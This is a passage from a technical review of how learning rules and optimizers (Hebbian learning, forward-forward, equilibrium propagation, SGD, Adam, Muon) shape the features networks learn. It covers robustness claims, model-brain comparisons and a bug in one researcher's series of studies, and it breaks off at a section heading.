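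Lance and Kieu left open whether a biologically plausible rule could find a different solution from backpropagation's and still be competitive. The Hebbian networks are competitive in accuracy, at least with a shallow network and small images. It is less clear whether their features differ from those learned with backpropagation, because Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón report features that become more complex and abstract from layer to layer, and networks trained with backpropagation are usually described the same way.

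One of their networks, which allowed only positive weights and filtered each input channel separately before combining them, did have unusual features. All the filters in its second and third layers had a centre-surround shape, meaning they respond to a spot that contrasts with its surroundings. The network's accuracy was 67.3%. But Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón cite earlier work that found centre-surround filters in backpropagation networks with the same kind of separate filtering, so the architecture is at least part of the explanation.

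*Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) reports a clearer difference. Its learning rule combines Hebbian learning with competition between neurons. The main experiments train a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons on handwritten digits. Backpropagation strengthened connections from pixels at the borders of the digits, where one digit differs from another, while the new rule strengthened connections from the central strokes that many versions of a digit share. A different Hebbian rule, by Krotov and Hopfield, stored something close to whole images.

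This makes sense because a rule that depends on correlations between pixels gets no information about which correlations help to distinguish a 3 from an 8. When backpropagation trained the output layer in both networks, the correlation-based rule gave slightly lower accuracy on the digits, 97.5% compared with 98.3%. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, where the variation between images has less to do with the class, with 46.1% compared with 55.3%.

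Sparsity depended less on the learning rule. When Inoue and colleagues prohibited negative weights, about 90% of the weights were effectively zero under both their rule and backpropagation, and 67% were under Krotov and Hopfield's rule. In this experiment, the constraint was enough to make backpropagation produce sparse connections, which many neuroscientists regard as a sign of brain-like learning.

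Depth is a common problem for Hebbian networks because each layer learns from the output of earlier layers and gets no feedback from later ones. When Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón reproduced an older hard-competition design, adding a fourth convolutional layer lowered its accuracy from 59.7% to 52.8%. Inoue and colleagues report the opposite pattern in a network with ten hidden layers, where their rule reached 91.3% on handwritten digits while backpropagation stayed near chance at 11.4%. But that network prohibited negative weights and rescaled the activations in an unusual way. Ordinary backpropagation networks of this depth can learn handwritten digits easily, so the result mainly shows that backpropagation works poorly under those constraints.

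### What forward-forward networks learn

Forward-forward networks also learn one layer at a time, but by comparing real and negative data. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of what these networks learn. Only a few neurons respond to any one input, individual neurons specialize, and the activity patterns for different classes form well-separated clusters. Inputs unlike the training data produce very little activity, which Terres-Escudero and colleagues use to detect unfamiliar images.

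The objective may explain these features better than the learning rule does, since ordinary classification training does not reward layers for being active on real data and quiet on negative data. To test this, an experimenter could keep this objective in every layer but let backpropagation send errors between layers. If the activity were still sparse and specialized, the lack of a backward pass could not be the cause.

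The various rules reach almost the same accuracy on handwritten digits. *Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback* (Srinivasan, Mignacco and colleagues, 2023) lists the best published results as 98.84% for forward-forward, 98.74% for feedback alignment and 98.55% for direct feedback alignment. These results come from different papers with different networks, so they mainly show that the task is too easy to distinguish the rules.

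Srinivasan and colleagues also studied PEPITA, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on an input altered by the network's error. PEPITA's inventors had tested it only on two-layer networks. Srinivasan and colleagues extended it to deeper ones but left convolutional networks for later work. They also showed that in a two-layer network, PEPITA's updates are very close to those of feedback alignment with backward weights that change during training. Two-layer networks trained with these rules would probably learn similar features, even though the rules look quite different. This is a reason not to count every new rule as an independent test of whether rules matter.

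### Claims about robustness

Several groups have reported that networks trained with alternative rules are more resistant to adversarial attacks. These attacks change an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Gradient attacks calculate how each pixel affects the network's error and change the pixels in the direction that increases it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step and projected gradient descent (PGD) in several. Query attacks use only the network's outputs for many trial images.

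A gradient attack may fail because the network is robust, meaning that no change of the permitted size would fool it, or because the attack did not obtain a useful gradient. For example, if a network first rounds each pixel to the nearest of a few values, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. A small change that pushes some pixels past a rounding boundary could still fool the network. This kind of failure is called gradient masking, and query attacks are one way to detect it.

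*Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi, 2025) compares networks that were pretrained on ImageNet with backpropagation and then fine-tuned on a new task with either backpropagation or sign-matching. Under the FGSM and PGD attacks, the networks fine-tuned with sign-matching were up to 72 percentage points more accurate. Under two query attacks, neither rule had a consistent advantage.

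We would expect this pattern if the gradient attacks were poorly aimed. Berriche and colleagues attribute the robustness to approximate gradients that hide the exact ones from the attack, and they suggest developing attacks suited to these rules. But an attacker who has the weights doesn't need a special attack. The backward weights don't affect the trained network's outputs, so the attacker can copy the forward weights into an ordinary network and compute the exact gradient. Lance and Kieu did this when they looked for the channels that mattered for dogs.

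Berriche and colleagues may also have tested far fewer images than they report. They describe attacks on 5,000 images per dataset, but nearly all the accuracies in their tables are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each came from a single batch of 32 images. The experiment gives no good reason to think that sign-matching makes a network more robust.

**Equilibrium propagation.** *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence of real robustness. It compares a four-layer convolutional network trained with equilibrium propagation to one trained with backpropagation, using five seeds. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. AutoAttack combines several gradient attacks with a query attack called Square.

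| Attack and strength | Backpropagation | Equilibrium propagation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 64% |
| PGD, 0.31 | 21% | 37% |
| PGD, 1.00 | 10% | 11% |
| AutoAttack, 3/255 | 15% | 27% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 7% | 6% |
| Square, 3/255 | 42% | 55% |
| Square, 8/255 | 12% | 24% |

The attack was appropriate for the equilibrium propagation network. Mansingh and colleagues computed exact gradients through the settling process and attacked the network at different stages of settling. More settling made the attack stronger, until the effect levelled off at about 70 steps, whereas it should have made the attack weaker if the settled state were masking the gradient. The network also kept its advantage under Square, an attack that uses no gradients. AutoAttack did more damage than Square alone, which is another sign that the gradients were useful to the attacker.

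The advantage disappears under the strongest gradient attacks, so the robustness is moderate. The CIFAR-10 results look stronger but probably contain a copying error, because the figures for equilibrium propagation under PGD and AutoAttack are identical at every attack strength, even though the two tests measure the size of a change differently.

A larger problem is that the two networks had different architectures. The equilibrium propagation network has connections running backward as well as forward and settles into a stable state before it produces an output, while the backpropagation network makes a single forward pass. Mansingh and colleagues had predicted that the feedback connections would make the network more robust. Equilibrium propagation approaches exact gradient descent as its nudge shrinks, so training the same two-way network with backpropagation would probably make it similarly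 robust. The experiment is therefore better evidence about feedback connections than about the learning rule.

**Hebbian learning.** Inoue and colleagues tested their rule on handwritten digits with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD. Under PGD, their network's accuracy held steady for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) and then declined gradually, while the accuracy of the network trained with backpropagation fell sharply. Across the rules they compared, PGD generally did more damage than FGSM, as expected when an attack can use the gradient. Two gradient attacks can't rule out gradient masking, but a query attack would be a simple further test.

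The difference in features makes it plausible that the robustness is real. A network that relies on the borders of digits can change its answer when a few border pixels change, while the central strokes are harder to disguise. However, the comparison used only networks without negative weights. This constraint lowered backpropagation's accuracy from 98.3% to 94.5%, and it may also have made that network easier to attack. Comparing the Hebbian network with an unconstrained backpropagation network of equal accuracy would show whether the Hebbian network is still more robust.

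## Comparisons with brain recordings

Many researchers study feedback alignment, predictive coding and Hebbian rules because one of them might describe how the brain learns. Nobody can watch all the synapses in a brain area change, so researchers often test these rules indirectly. They train copies of one network with different rules, show the same images to the networks and to a person or monkey, and check which network's activity is most like the brain's. If one rule clearly gives the closest match, the brain may use something like it.

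This inference works only if a learning rule detectably affects the representation a network has after training, and it needs the same controls as any other comparison of rules. For example, *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) uses recordings from monkeys making decisions to compare its rule with backpropagation at matched task performance.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether similarity scores can identify a system's architecture by replacing the brain with artificial networks whose architectures they knew. The usual scores, including CKA, varied a lot in how well they identified the correct architecture, and the result depended partly on which images the networks were given. If it is hard to identify an architecture from these scores, it may well be hard to identify a learning rule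 from them too.

### A lead that came from a bug

In 2026 Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher in Switzerland, published a series of papers comparing learning rules with brain data. Most of the early findings failed Leutenegger's own later checks.

The networks were small, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Leutenegger trained them on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, using five seeds each for backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). STDP is a Hebbian rule that strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. These networks' neurons don't fire, so the code turned their activations into random spike trains of ten time steps. In the predictive coding and STDP networks, gradients trained the final classifier.

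The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Three people had each seen the same 720 photographs of objects once. Leutenegger used RSA to compare each network with each brain area.

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) first reported that training reduced similarity to V1 under every learning rule, but much less under predictive coding and STDP. Similarity fell from about 0.09 to 0.10 before training to 0.064 for predictive coding, 0.059 for STDP, 0.022 for backpropagation and 0.019 for feedback alignment. Leutenegger concluded that local rules preserve brain-like structure that backpropagation's global error signal destroys.

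The difference came from a bug in the predictive coding and STDP code. The networks used batch normalization, which measures the average and spread of each channel's activity and rescales them to standard values. During training, the network takes these measurements from the current batch of images, and afterwards it should use stored ones. The buggy code kept using the current batch even when set to use stored measurements. These networks therefore rescaled their activity for each batch of test photographs, which removed the drift that Leutenegger was trying to measure.

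With the bug fixed, training reduced V1 similarity by 0.040 for predictive coding, 0.031 for backpropagation and 0.018 for STDP. Predictive coding now lost more similarity than backpropagation, the reverse of the original claim, while STDP still lost less than backpropagation.

Even the repaired result is poor evidence about predictive coding. That network's first-layer weights moved by only about 2% of their initial size, compared with 29% under backpropagation, and its third-layer weights did not change. Leutenegger suggests that the loss of similarity may have come from changes in the stored normalization values rather than in the weights, but did not test this.

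### Image size and brightness

The earlier example of an untrained network that matched V1 better than a trained one also came from this series. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* showed that the untrained network's lead depended on the size of the test photographs. The networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but Leutenegger had tested them on images 224 pixels wide. The table gives the corrected results, along with the accuracies from *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*.

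| Network | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Human V1 similarity, 32 pixels | Human V1 similarity, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.042 | 0.027 |

Enlarging the photographs halved backpropagation's score without any change to the network. A mismatch between training and test sizes does not seem to explain the drop, because two larger networks trained on 224-pixel images also matched V1 best at low resolution. Leutenegger also shrank the photographs to 32 pixels and then enlarged them again, which removed the extra detail. The untrained network's lead was then 0.035, slightly more than the 0.030 with full detail, so the extra detail was not responsible either.

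All these similarities are tiny, partly because the brain data are noisy. One person's V1 distances correlated at only 0.051 with the average of the other two people's. Each photograph's average brightness, a single number, scored 0.054, as high as the best network. When brightness alone does this well, the comparison is unlikely to detect the effect of a learning rule.

In the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a higher visual area that responds to objects, most of the trained networks scored slightly above the untrained one, but Leutenegger found no significant differences among the trained networks. The predictive coding network scored above the untrained one even though the layer compared with LOC still had its initial weights. In the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage of object recognition, the scores did not distinguish any of the networks, trained or untrained.

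Recordings from single neurons are less noisy. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared the same networks with the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 135 texture images. After the repair, STDP scored 0.266, while the other trained networks and the untrained one scored between 0.156 and 0.178. STDP also scored highest in V2, the next visual area.

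This is the series' best evidence that a learning rule might produce more brain-like activity, but the repaired analysis used only one seed. The STDP network also started with first-layer weights about 2.4 times as large as those of the untrained network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Testing the STDP network before training would show how much of its lead was there from the start.

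### How normalization reversed a ranking

In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) traced the untrained network's lead to how the voxel responses were processed. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to almost any image. If this shared profile is not removed from the data, it can dominate the correlations between images.

Suppose two images produce exactly opposite patterns in three voxels, (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1). Their correlation is −1. Adding a shared profile of (−3, 0, 3) to both gives (−2, −2, 4) and (−4, 2, 2), whose correlation is +0.5. If both images excite the profile twice as strongly, the correlation rises to +0.85. RSA then mostly measures how strongly each image activates the area, and much less what distinguishes one image from another.

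Leutenegger tested this explanation on a second dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset, using 515 photographs that eight people had seen. The table shows the untrained network's V1 score minus the backpropagation network's score, both calculated from responses to single presentations.

| Normalization of voxel responses | First dataset (3 people) | Natural Scenes Dataset (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
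| Across all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Normalizing across all sessions failed in the first dataset because each person saw all 720 photographs in one session, so subtracting an average over 12 sessions left that session's own profile in the data. Before downloading the Natural Scenes Dataset, Leutenegger predicted that leaving its data unnormalized would produce the untrained network's lead, and it did in all eight people.

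The lead also depended on other choices, such as the distance measure and whether to standardize the network's channels. Of 28 distinct analyses of the first dataset, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured backpropagation and 14 were inconclusive. In the second dataset, none of the 28 clearly favoured the untrained network under the standard normalization. The claim that training reduces V1 similarity was just as sensitive to these choices. With standardized channels, the backpropagation network scored 0.011 higher than the untrained one in the first dataset.

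Leutenegger also used ridge regression, which predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's features and is unaffected by a constant profile. On this measure, the backpropagation network did better than the untrained network in both datasets, and better than the feedback alignment, predictive coding and STDP networks in every seed in the first dataset. This is the opposite of what the series originally reported, but it doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation. The backpropagation network was by far the most accurate at its own task, and the predictive coding network's early layers had barely changed during training. Simple maps of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of these networks did in both datasets.

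Leutenegger acknowledges several limits. The first dataset came from only three people, one of whom had a weak signal, and 24 of the 88 predictions written down in advance failed. Leutenegger had also seen some of the results before running the main ridge analysis. One person did the whole series, and all its comparisons of learning rules use one small network design. The measurement problems are likely to affect other studies, but the rankings of the rules may not hold in larger networks.

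### Looking for backpropagated errors in the brain

Another approach is to look for error signals in the brain. If the brain used a form of backpropagation, some of its activity might carry errors from higher visual areas back to lower ones. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal using DINOv3, an image model from Meta. DINOv3 learns without labels, by training one network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

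For each image, the researchers calculated DINOv3's activations and gradients at 12 layers, compressed each set to 300 numbers, and used weighted sums of these to predict brain responses. They used fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset to locate brain activity and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, to time it. The MEG data came from four people who viewed 22,500 images.

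Raugel and colleagues expected that, if the brain sent errors back in this way, the gradients would predict some brain activity, would do so later than the activations did, and would match the higher areas before the lower ones.

As expected, activations from shallow layers best predicted areas near V1 and peaked early, while those from deep layers best predicted more distant areas and peaked later. The gradients also predicted brain activity. Adding them to the activations improved the predictions, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared.

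But the order of the gradients did not fit backpropagation. The gradients of all 12 layers peaked at the same time as the activations of the last layer. Gradients from deeper layers tended to best match areas closer to V1, with a correlation of −0.27 between layer depth and distance from V1. Combining eight vision models gave the same overall pattern.

Gradients' ability to predict brain activity is weak evidence that the brain computes them. A gradient depends on the image, so it can contain information about the image that the compressed activations leave out. A useful control would be to add features from an unrelated network, which might improve the predictions just as much.

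The mismatch in order counts against one specific mechanism, in which a separate wave of activity carries gradients like DINOv3's down through the visual areas. It cannot exclude backpropagation in general, for several reasons:

- The brain may have a different objective, in which case its gradients would differ from DINOv3's even if it computed them exactly.
- The errors might take the form of very small changes in activity, as they do in the versions of predictive coding that approximate backpropagation.
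- Raugel and colleagues note that fMRI and MEG cannot resolve signals at single synapses or in separate layers of the cortex.
- They reduced the MEG data to 30 samples per second, so a wave that crossed all the areas in less than about 33 milliseconds would appear simultaneous.
- The participants were looking at pictures, not learning a new visual skill, so there may have been few errors to send.

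The result does not favour another learning rule either, because all eight models learned by backpropagation and Raugel and colleagues did not test the predictions of predictive coding or a Hebbian rule. This evidence does not fully support their conclusion that brains and deep networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms.

### Identifying a rule while a network learns

Most of these brain data come from adults, who learned to see long ago. Recordings made during learning might contain more information about the learning rule. In 2020, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues tested this in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, using artificial networks whose learning rules they knew.

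The researchers trained 1,056 networks with ten architectures on four tasks, three using images and one using sounds. The four training algorithms were SGD with momentum, Adam, feedback alignment, and information alignment, which avoids weight transport by training the backward weights separately. At regular intervals, the researchers recorded summary statistics for each layer, such as the median weight or the overall size of the activations. They then trained a classifier to identify the training algorithm from these statistics.

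The best classifier was right more than 99% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Many of the test networks differed only in seed or batch size from networks in the classifier's training data, which probably made the task easier. But accuracy fell only slightly on architectures that were not in the training data. It fell further when the classifier was trained only on networks that learned with labels and tested on networks that learned without them.

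Nayebi and colleagues also simulated the limits of real experiments by adding noise and sampling only some of the neurons. In this test, the classifier had to distinguish feedback alignment from information alignment in one architecture, so chance accuracy was 50%. With the most noise and only 0.003% of the neurons, which they consider close to what electrodes can now record, accuracy was 82% using activations but only 52% using weights. Measurements spread widely over training were more useful than the same number taken close together.

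The simulation shows that the training algorithm detectably affects at least the course of learning. However, the classifier may be detecting only the typical size of the weights or activations, which can differ between networks with similar features. The method would also be hard to apply to a brain, because the classifier was trained on hundreds of networks with known algorithms, and no such labelled examples exist for animals. It can also only choose among the four algorithms it was trained on, so it would assign one of them even to a brain that used a different one, such as predictive coding or a purely Hebbian rule.

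Attempts to infer learning rules from real recordings have had to assume much about the rule in advance. Nayebi and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Lim and colleagues that inferred a Hebbian-style rule from the responses of monkey neurons to new and familiar pictures, but only after assuming the general form of the rule and the circuit. Similar rules are difficult to tell apart even at one synapse. *A framework for studying synaptic plasticity with neural spike train data* (2014) could track how a connection's strength changed over time, but could not determine whether the size of each STDP change depended on the connection's current strength.

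Existing recordings can count against particular proposals for how a brain might transmit error signals, but they cannot show which of the main learning rules it uses. According to Nayebi and colleagues, a 2020 study by Kunin and colleagues found that time-averaged recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of adult macaques could not distinguish many classes of learning rule, even with the architecture fixed. The rules may still produce different features that the measurements are too crude to show.

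A better experiment would track the same few hundred neurons for weeks while an animal learns something new. It would focus on where the learning rules' predictions differ, such as whether activity moves toward the correct answer before the connections change.

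## How SGD, Adam and Muon change the features learned

Two networks trained by backpropagation can still differ because of the optimizer. SGD, Adam and Muon all start from the same gradient but turn it into different weight updates. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, the newest of the three, in 2024, and developers have since used it for large language models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

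### Three steps from one gradient

The weights between two layers form a matrix W, and their gradient G is a matrix of the same shape. With step size η, the SGD update is

W ← W − ηG.

Adam keeps a running average M of recent gradients and a running average Q of their squares. It divides one by the square root of the other, entry by entry:

W ← W − η M / (√Q + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, this reduces to the sign of each entry, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. Theorists often study a simplified Adam called signGD, which does this on every step.

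Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of independent directions, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength called a singular value. Muon averages recent gradients into M, splits M into its directions as U S Vᵀ, where S holds the strengths, and then sets every non-zero strength to 1:

W ← W − η U Vᵀ.

In practice, a short series of matrix multiplications approximates this step. Developers usually apply Muon only to the hidden layers and use another optimizer, such as Adam, for the input embeddings and the output layer.

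Suppose the gradient has the rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). It is the sum of a direction of strength 10, which treats the two inputs alike, and a direction of strength 2, which contrasts them. On the first step the optimizers subtract these matrices, multiplied by η:

| Optimizer | Rows of the step | Strength of the shared direction | Strength of the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (6, 4), (4, 6) | 10 | 2 |
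| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SGD keeps the five-to-one imbalance between the two directions, and Muon removes it. Adam drops the weaker direction entirely, but this result depends on the coordinates. For a gradient with rows (10, 0) and (0, 2), which has the same two strengths, Adam would take the same step as Muon.

*Spectral Allocation* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Adam typically reduces the imbalance in Transformers but does not remove it. It also reports that, on data not used to compute the gradient, the strongest direction tolerated only a small step, while most of the others tolerated steps several times larger. This helps explain why Muon trains faster, but it does not show whether the resulting features differ.

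### The order of learning

In the earlier linear network with distinctions of strength 3 and 1, gradient descent from tiny weights learns the stronger distinction first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how, under a simplified Muon without momentum, every distinction instead grows at the same rate, with strength t² after time t, until it reaches its target. The network therefore finishes learning the weaker distinction at time 1 and the stronger one at about 1.73.

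Gradient descent adds components one at a time, strongest first, which is a form of simplicity bias that the simplified Muon lacks. Both optimizers still produce the same final features in this network, because both end up splitting each distinction equally between the two layers. The order matters more when a network could fit the data in several ways, since a feature learned early may leave little error for other features to correct.

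### A straight boundary and a bent one

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which gradient descent and Adam reach different solutions. In one simulation, one class forms a cluster around (−0.375, 0), and the other forms two, around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). A vertical line, which uses only the horizontal coordinate, separates the classes fairly well. The best boundary uses both coordinates and bends around the cluster on the left.

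The network has one hidden layer, with output weights fixed at +1 or −1. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that under gradient descent with very small steps, every hidden neuron ends up aligned with the horizontal axis, so the boundary is straight. Under signGD, the neurons with positive output weights end up pointing diagonally up or down, and the boundary bends.

We can see why by following a neuron that points 20 degrees above the horizontal and has a positive output weight. It responds to most of the points in both right-hand clusters. Their horizontal contributions to the gradient add up, while their vertical contributions mostly cancel. If the clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient is about nine times as large horizontally as vertically. A gradient descent step therefore points about 6 degrees above the horizontal and turns the neuron toward the axis. signGD ignores the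 sizes of the gradient's components and moves equally far horizontally and vertically, which turns the neuron toward 45 degrees.

The proof assumes unlimited data, no momentum and a simplified loss. Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that Adam with momentum learns a boundary that bends more than gradient descent's, but this proof covers only clusters with no spread. In their simulations of this task with finite data, Adam was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate.

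The differences were larger on images with a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not in general. In one experiment, handwritten zeros had a red patch in the corner, while ones and twos had a green patch. On test images with the colours swapped, the network trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate and the one trained with Adam was 86% accurate.

Another experiment placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. On the hardest combination of digit and vehicle, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks relied heavily on the digit. The researchers then retrained only the last layer on data in which all combinations were equally common, and accuracy rose to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. The hidden layers of the SGD network therefore already contained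 a lot of information about the vehicles that its output layer barely used, and the hidden layers of the Adam network contained more.

Vasudeva and colleagues also report better accuracy with Adam than with SGD on the hardest group in four standard benchmarks. On the two image benchmarks the gains were 1.5 and 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. On the two text benchmarks they were 13 and 26 points, but SGD often trains Transformers poorly. On the toxic comment benchmark, where the gain was 26 points, SGD was also 11 points worse on average across the groups, so part of the gap may come from a generally weaker network. The other text result is more convincing because the average accuracies differed by less than 2 points.

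### Muon on photographs, text and 3D shapes

If treating directions more equally leads to richer features, Muon should learn them too. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image networks on ImageNet and a GPT-2 language model on web text. They then tested the image networks on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, and the language model on text with typing errors. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

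| Network | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional), accuracy | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S (Transformer), accuracy | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, perplexity | | 39.7 | 37.9 |

To test whether the features were useful for other tasks, they froze the image networks and trained a new linear classifier on satellite images, flowers, food or cars. Muon matched or beat SGD and Adam in all eight combinations of network and task.

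Training with Muon also gave the network's hidden activity a higher effective rank, which measures how many directions the activity spreads across. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, the effective rank was 1.9 with Adam, 3.4 with SGD and 6.9 with Muon. But a higher rank doesn't always go with better features, since ViT-S had a higher rank when trained with SGD than with Adam and did worse on corrupted photographs.

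Ruan and colleagues also prove that Muon separates similar classes more than Adam does in a one-layer classifier when both reach the same training loss. The classes fall into groups, such as breeds of dog, and each input combines a part shared by its group with a part unique to its class. If the two parts are equally strong and each group has 100 classes, Adam amplifies differences between groups 101 times as much as differences within them, compared with about 10 times for Muon.

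The experiments are harder to interpret than the theorem. The researchers gave each optimizer the same amount of training and chose its settings by performance on clean data. If Muon's networks were better on clean inputs, they would probably also be better on damaged ones, even if they were no less sensitive to damage.

*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) helps to separate these possibilities. It compares Adam and Muon on clean and corrupted 3D shapes, using networks that recognize the shapes. One of the networks, EGNN, is equivariant to rotation, which here means that turning an object cannot change its predicted class.

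| Network | Adam, clean | Adam, corrupted | Muon, clean | Muon, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 65.8% | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 72.9% | 87.2% | 75.9% |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 75.3% | 89.1% | 77.8% |

On these shapes, networks trained with Muon were more accurate throughout. Corruption lowered every network's accuracy by 11 to 12 points with either optimizer, so there was no clear sign that Muon also made them more robust.

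Muon's networks again had a higher effective rank in most layers, about double Adam's in the last layer of EGNN. Stupariu and Manolache do not claim that the higher rank caused the higher accuracy. Muon had a lower average error on nine of twelve molecular properties in one dataset, although many of the differences were small. It made little difference on a second molecular dataset and did worse on a third.

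### Tasks on which SGD does better

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks on which Muon's equal treatment of directions would do harm. In one, each training image showed a handwritten digit and a bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. They tested the networks on images in which the digit and the pixel indicated different labels. At the end of training, the SGD-trained network's answers mostly matched the digit, while the Muon-trained network's mostly matched the pixel.

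A linear classifier could recover either feature perfectly from the last hidden layer of each network, so both networks contained both features. The optimizer had changed which feature the output relied on. When the experimenters made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed, and Muon recognized digits without the pixel better than SGD did.

This reversal explains the apparent conflict with the results of Vasudeva and colleagues. SGD favours whichever feature has the strongest effect early in training. That helps when the strong feature is the right one, as it was when the pixel was dim, and hurts when it is spurious, as the coloured patch was. Adam did worse than SGD when the pixel was dim, so it does not always resist spurious features either.

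Their other experiments tested whether networks learn structure that several tasks share. One linear network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs. The correct answer depended only on the number, and training covered 14 of the 49 pairs of source and output. The network also gave the right answers on the other 35 pairs when trained with SGD, but when trained with the simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairs perfectly and failed on the rest.

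A solution that all the pairs share receives a gradient from every pair, so SGD learns it faster than separate solutions for each pair. Muon removes differences in gradient strength, so the shared solution loses this advantage.

The last experiment used a small Transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. It could also count in steps of −2 when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW. However, the SGD-trained model also failed when the experimenters added layer normalization or the usual feedforward layers, replaced squared error with cross-entropy, or gave each attention head fewer dimensions. Language models normally use layer normalization, feedforward layers and cross-entropy, so this result is weak evidence about them.

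The two Muon studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that Muon's networks use more directions than SGD's, but they differ on whether this helps. Ruan and colleagues tested networks on damaged versions of familiar inputs and on new tasks with further training, where having many features is useful. Dragutinović and colleagues tested new combinations without further training, on tasks they had designed to have one compact solution.

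The brightness experiment directly supports this account for spurious features, because it changed only the data. The account is plausible but less certain for shared structure. A better test would train a standard language model with each optimizer and withhold some combinations of familiar skills from training. Dragutinović and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-2 memorized more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

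### Tuning, training loss and stopping time

An optimizer may appear to change the solution when it merely had a better learning rate, fitted the training data more closely or stopped at a luckier moment. The studies control for these to different degrees:

| Comparison | Learning rate | When the researchers compared the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Vasudeva and colleagues, coloured patch | One reported for each optimizer | At the same training loss |
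| Vasudeva and colleagues, synthetic features | Best of several | At the same training loss and at the end |
| Dragutinović and colleagues, digit and pixel | Best of several | At peak accuracy and after a longer run |
| Ruan and colleagues, photographs and text | Best of several | After the same amount of training |
| Stupariu and Manolache, 3D shapes | Best of several | At each run's best checkpoint |

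The experiment with synthetic features has the best controls. Each input was a list of 50 values, each +1 or −1. A rule involving eight of the values always gave the label, and one other value matched the label 90% of the time. At equal training loss, test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. Both networks learned the misleading value early, but the SGD network continued to rely on it, while the Adam network later came to rely mostly on the full rule. With three other choices of starting weights, Adam's lead was only 2 to 3 points, though it remained at the end of training.

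Both optimizers fitted the training pairs perfectly, so training loss cannot explain the failure on new pairs of source and output either. Stopping time matters more in the experiment with the digit and the pixel, because the peak accuracies depend on stopping at the right time, and finding that time would require test images without the pixel. But after 100 epochs, ten times the usual length, SGD's network still relied more on the digit and Muon's more on the pixel.

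The choice of optimizer therefore does change the solution in some ways. The sizes of these effects are less certain, because the learning rate can also change what a network learns, and the rate that gives the best accuracy may not be the best for learning a particular feature.

### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

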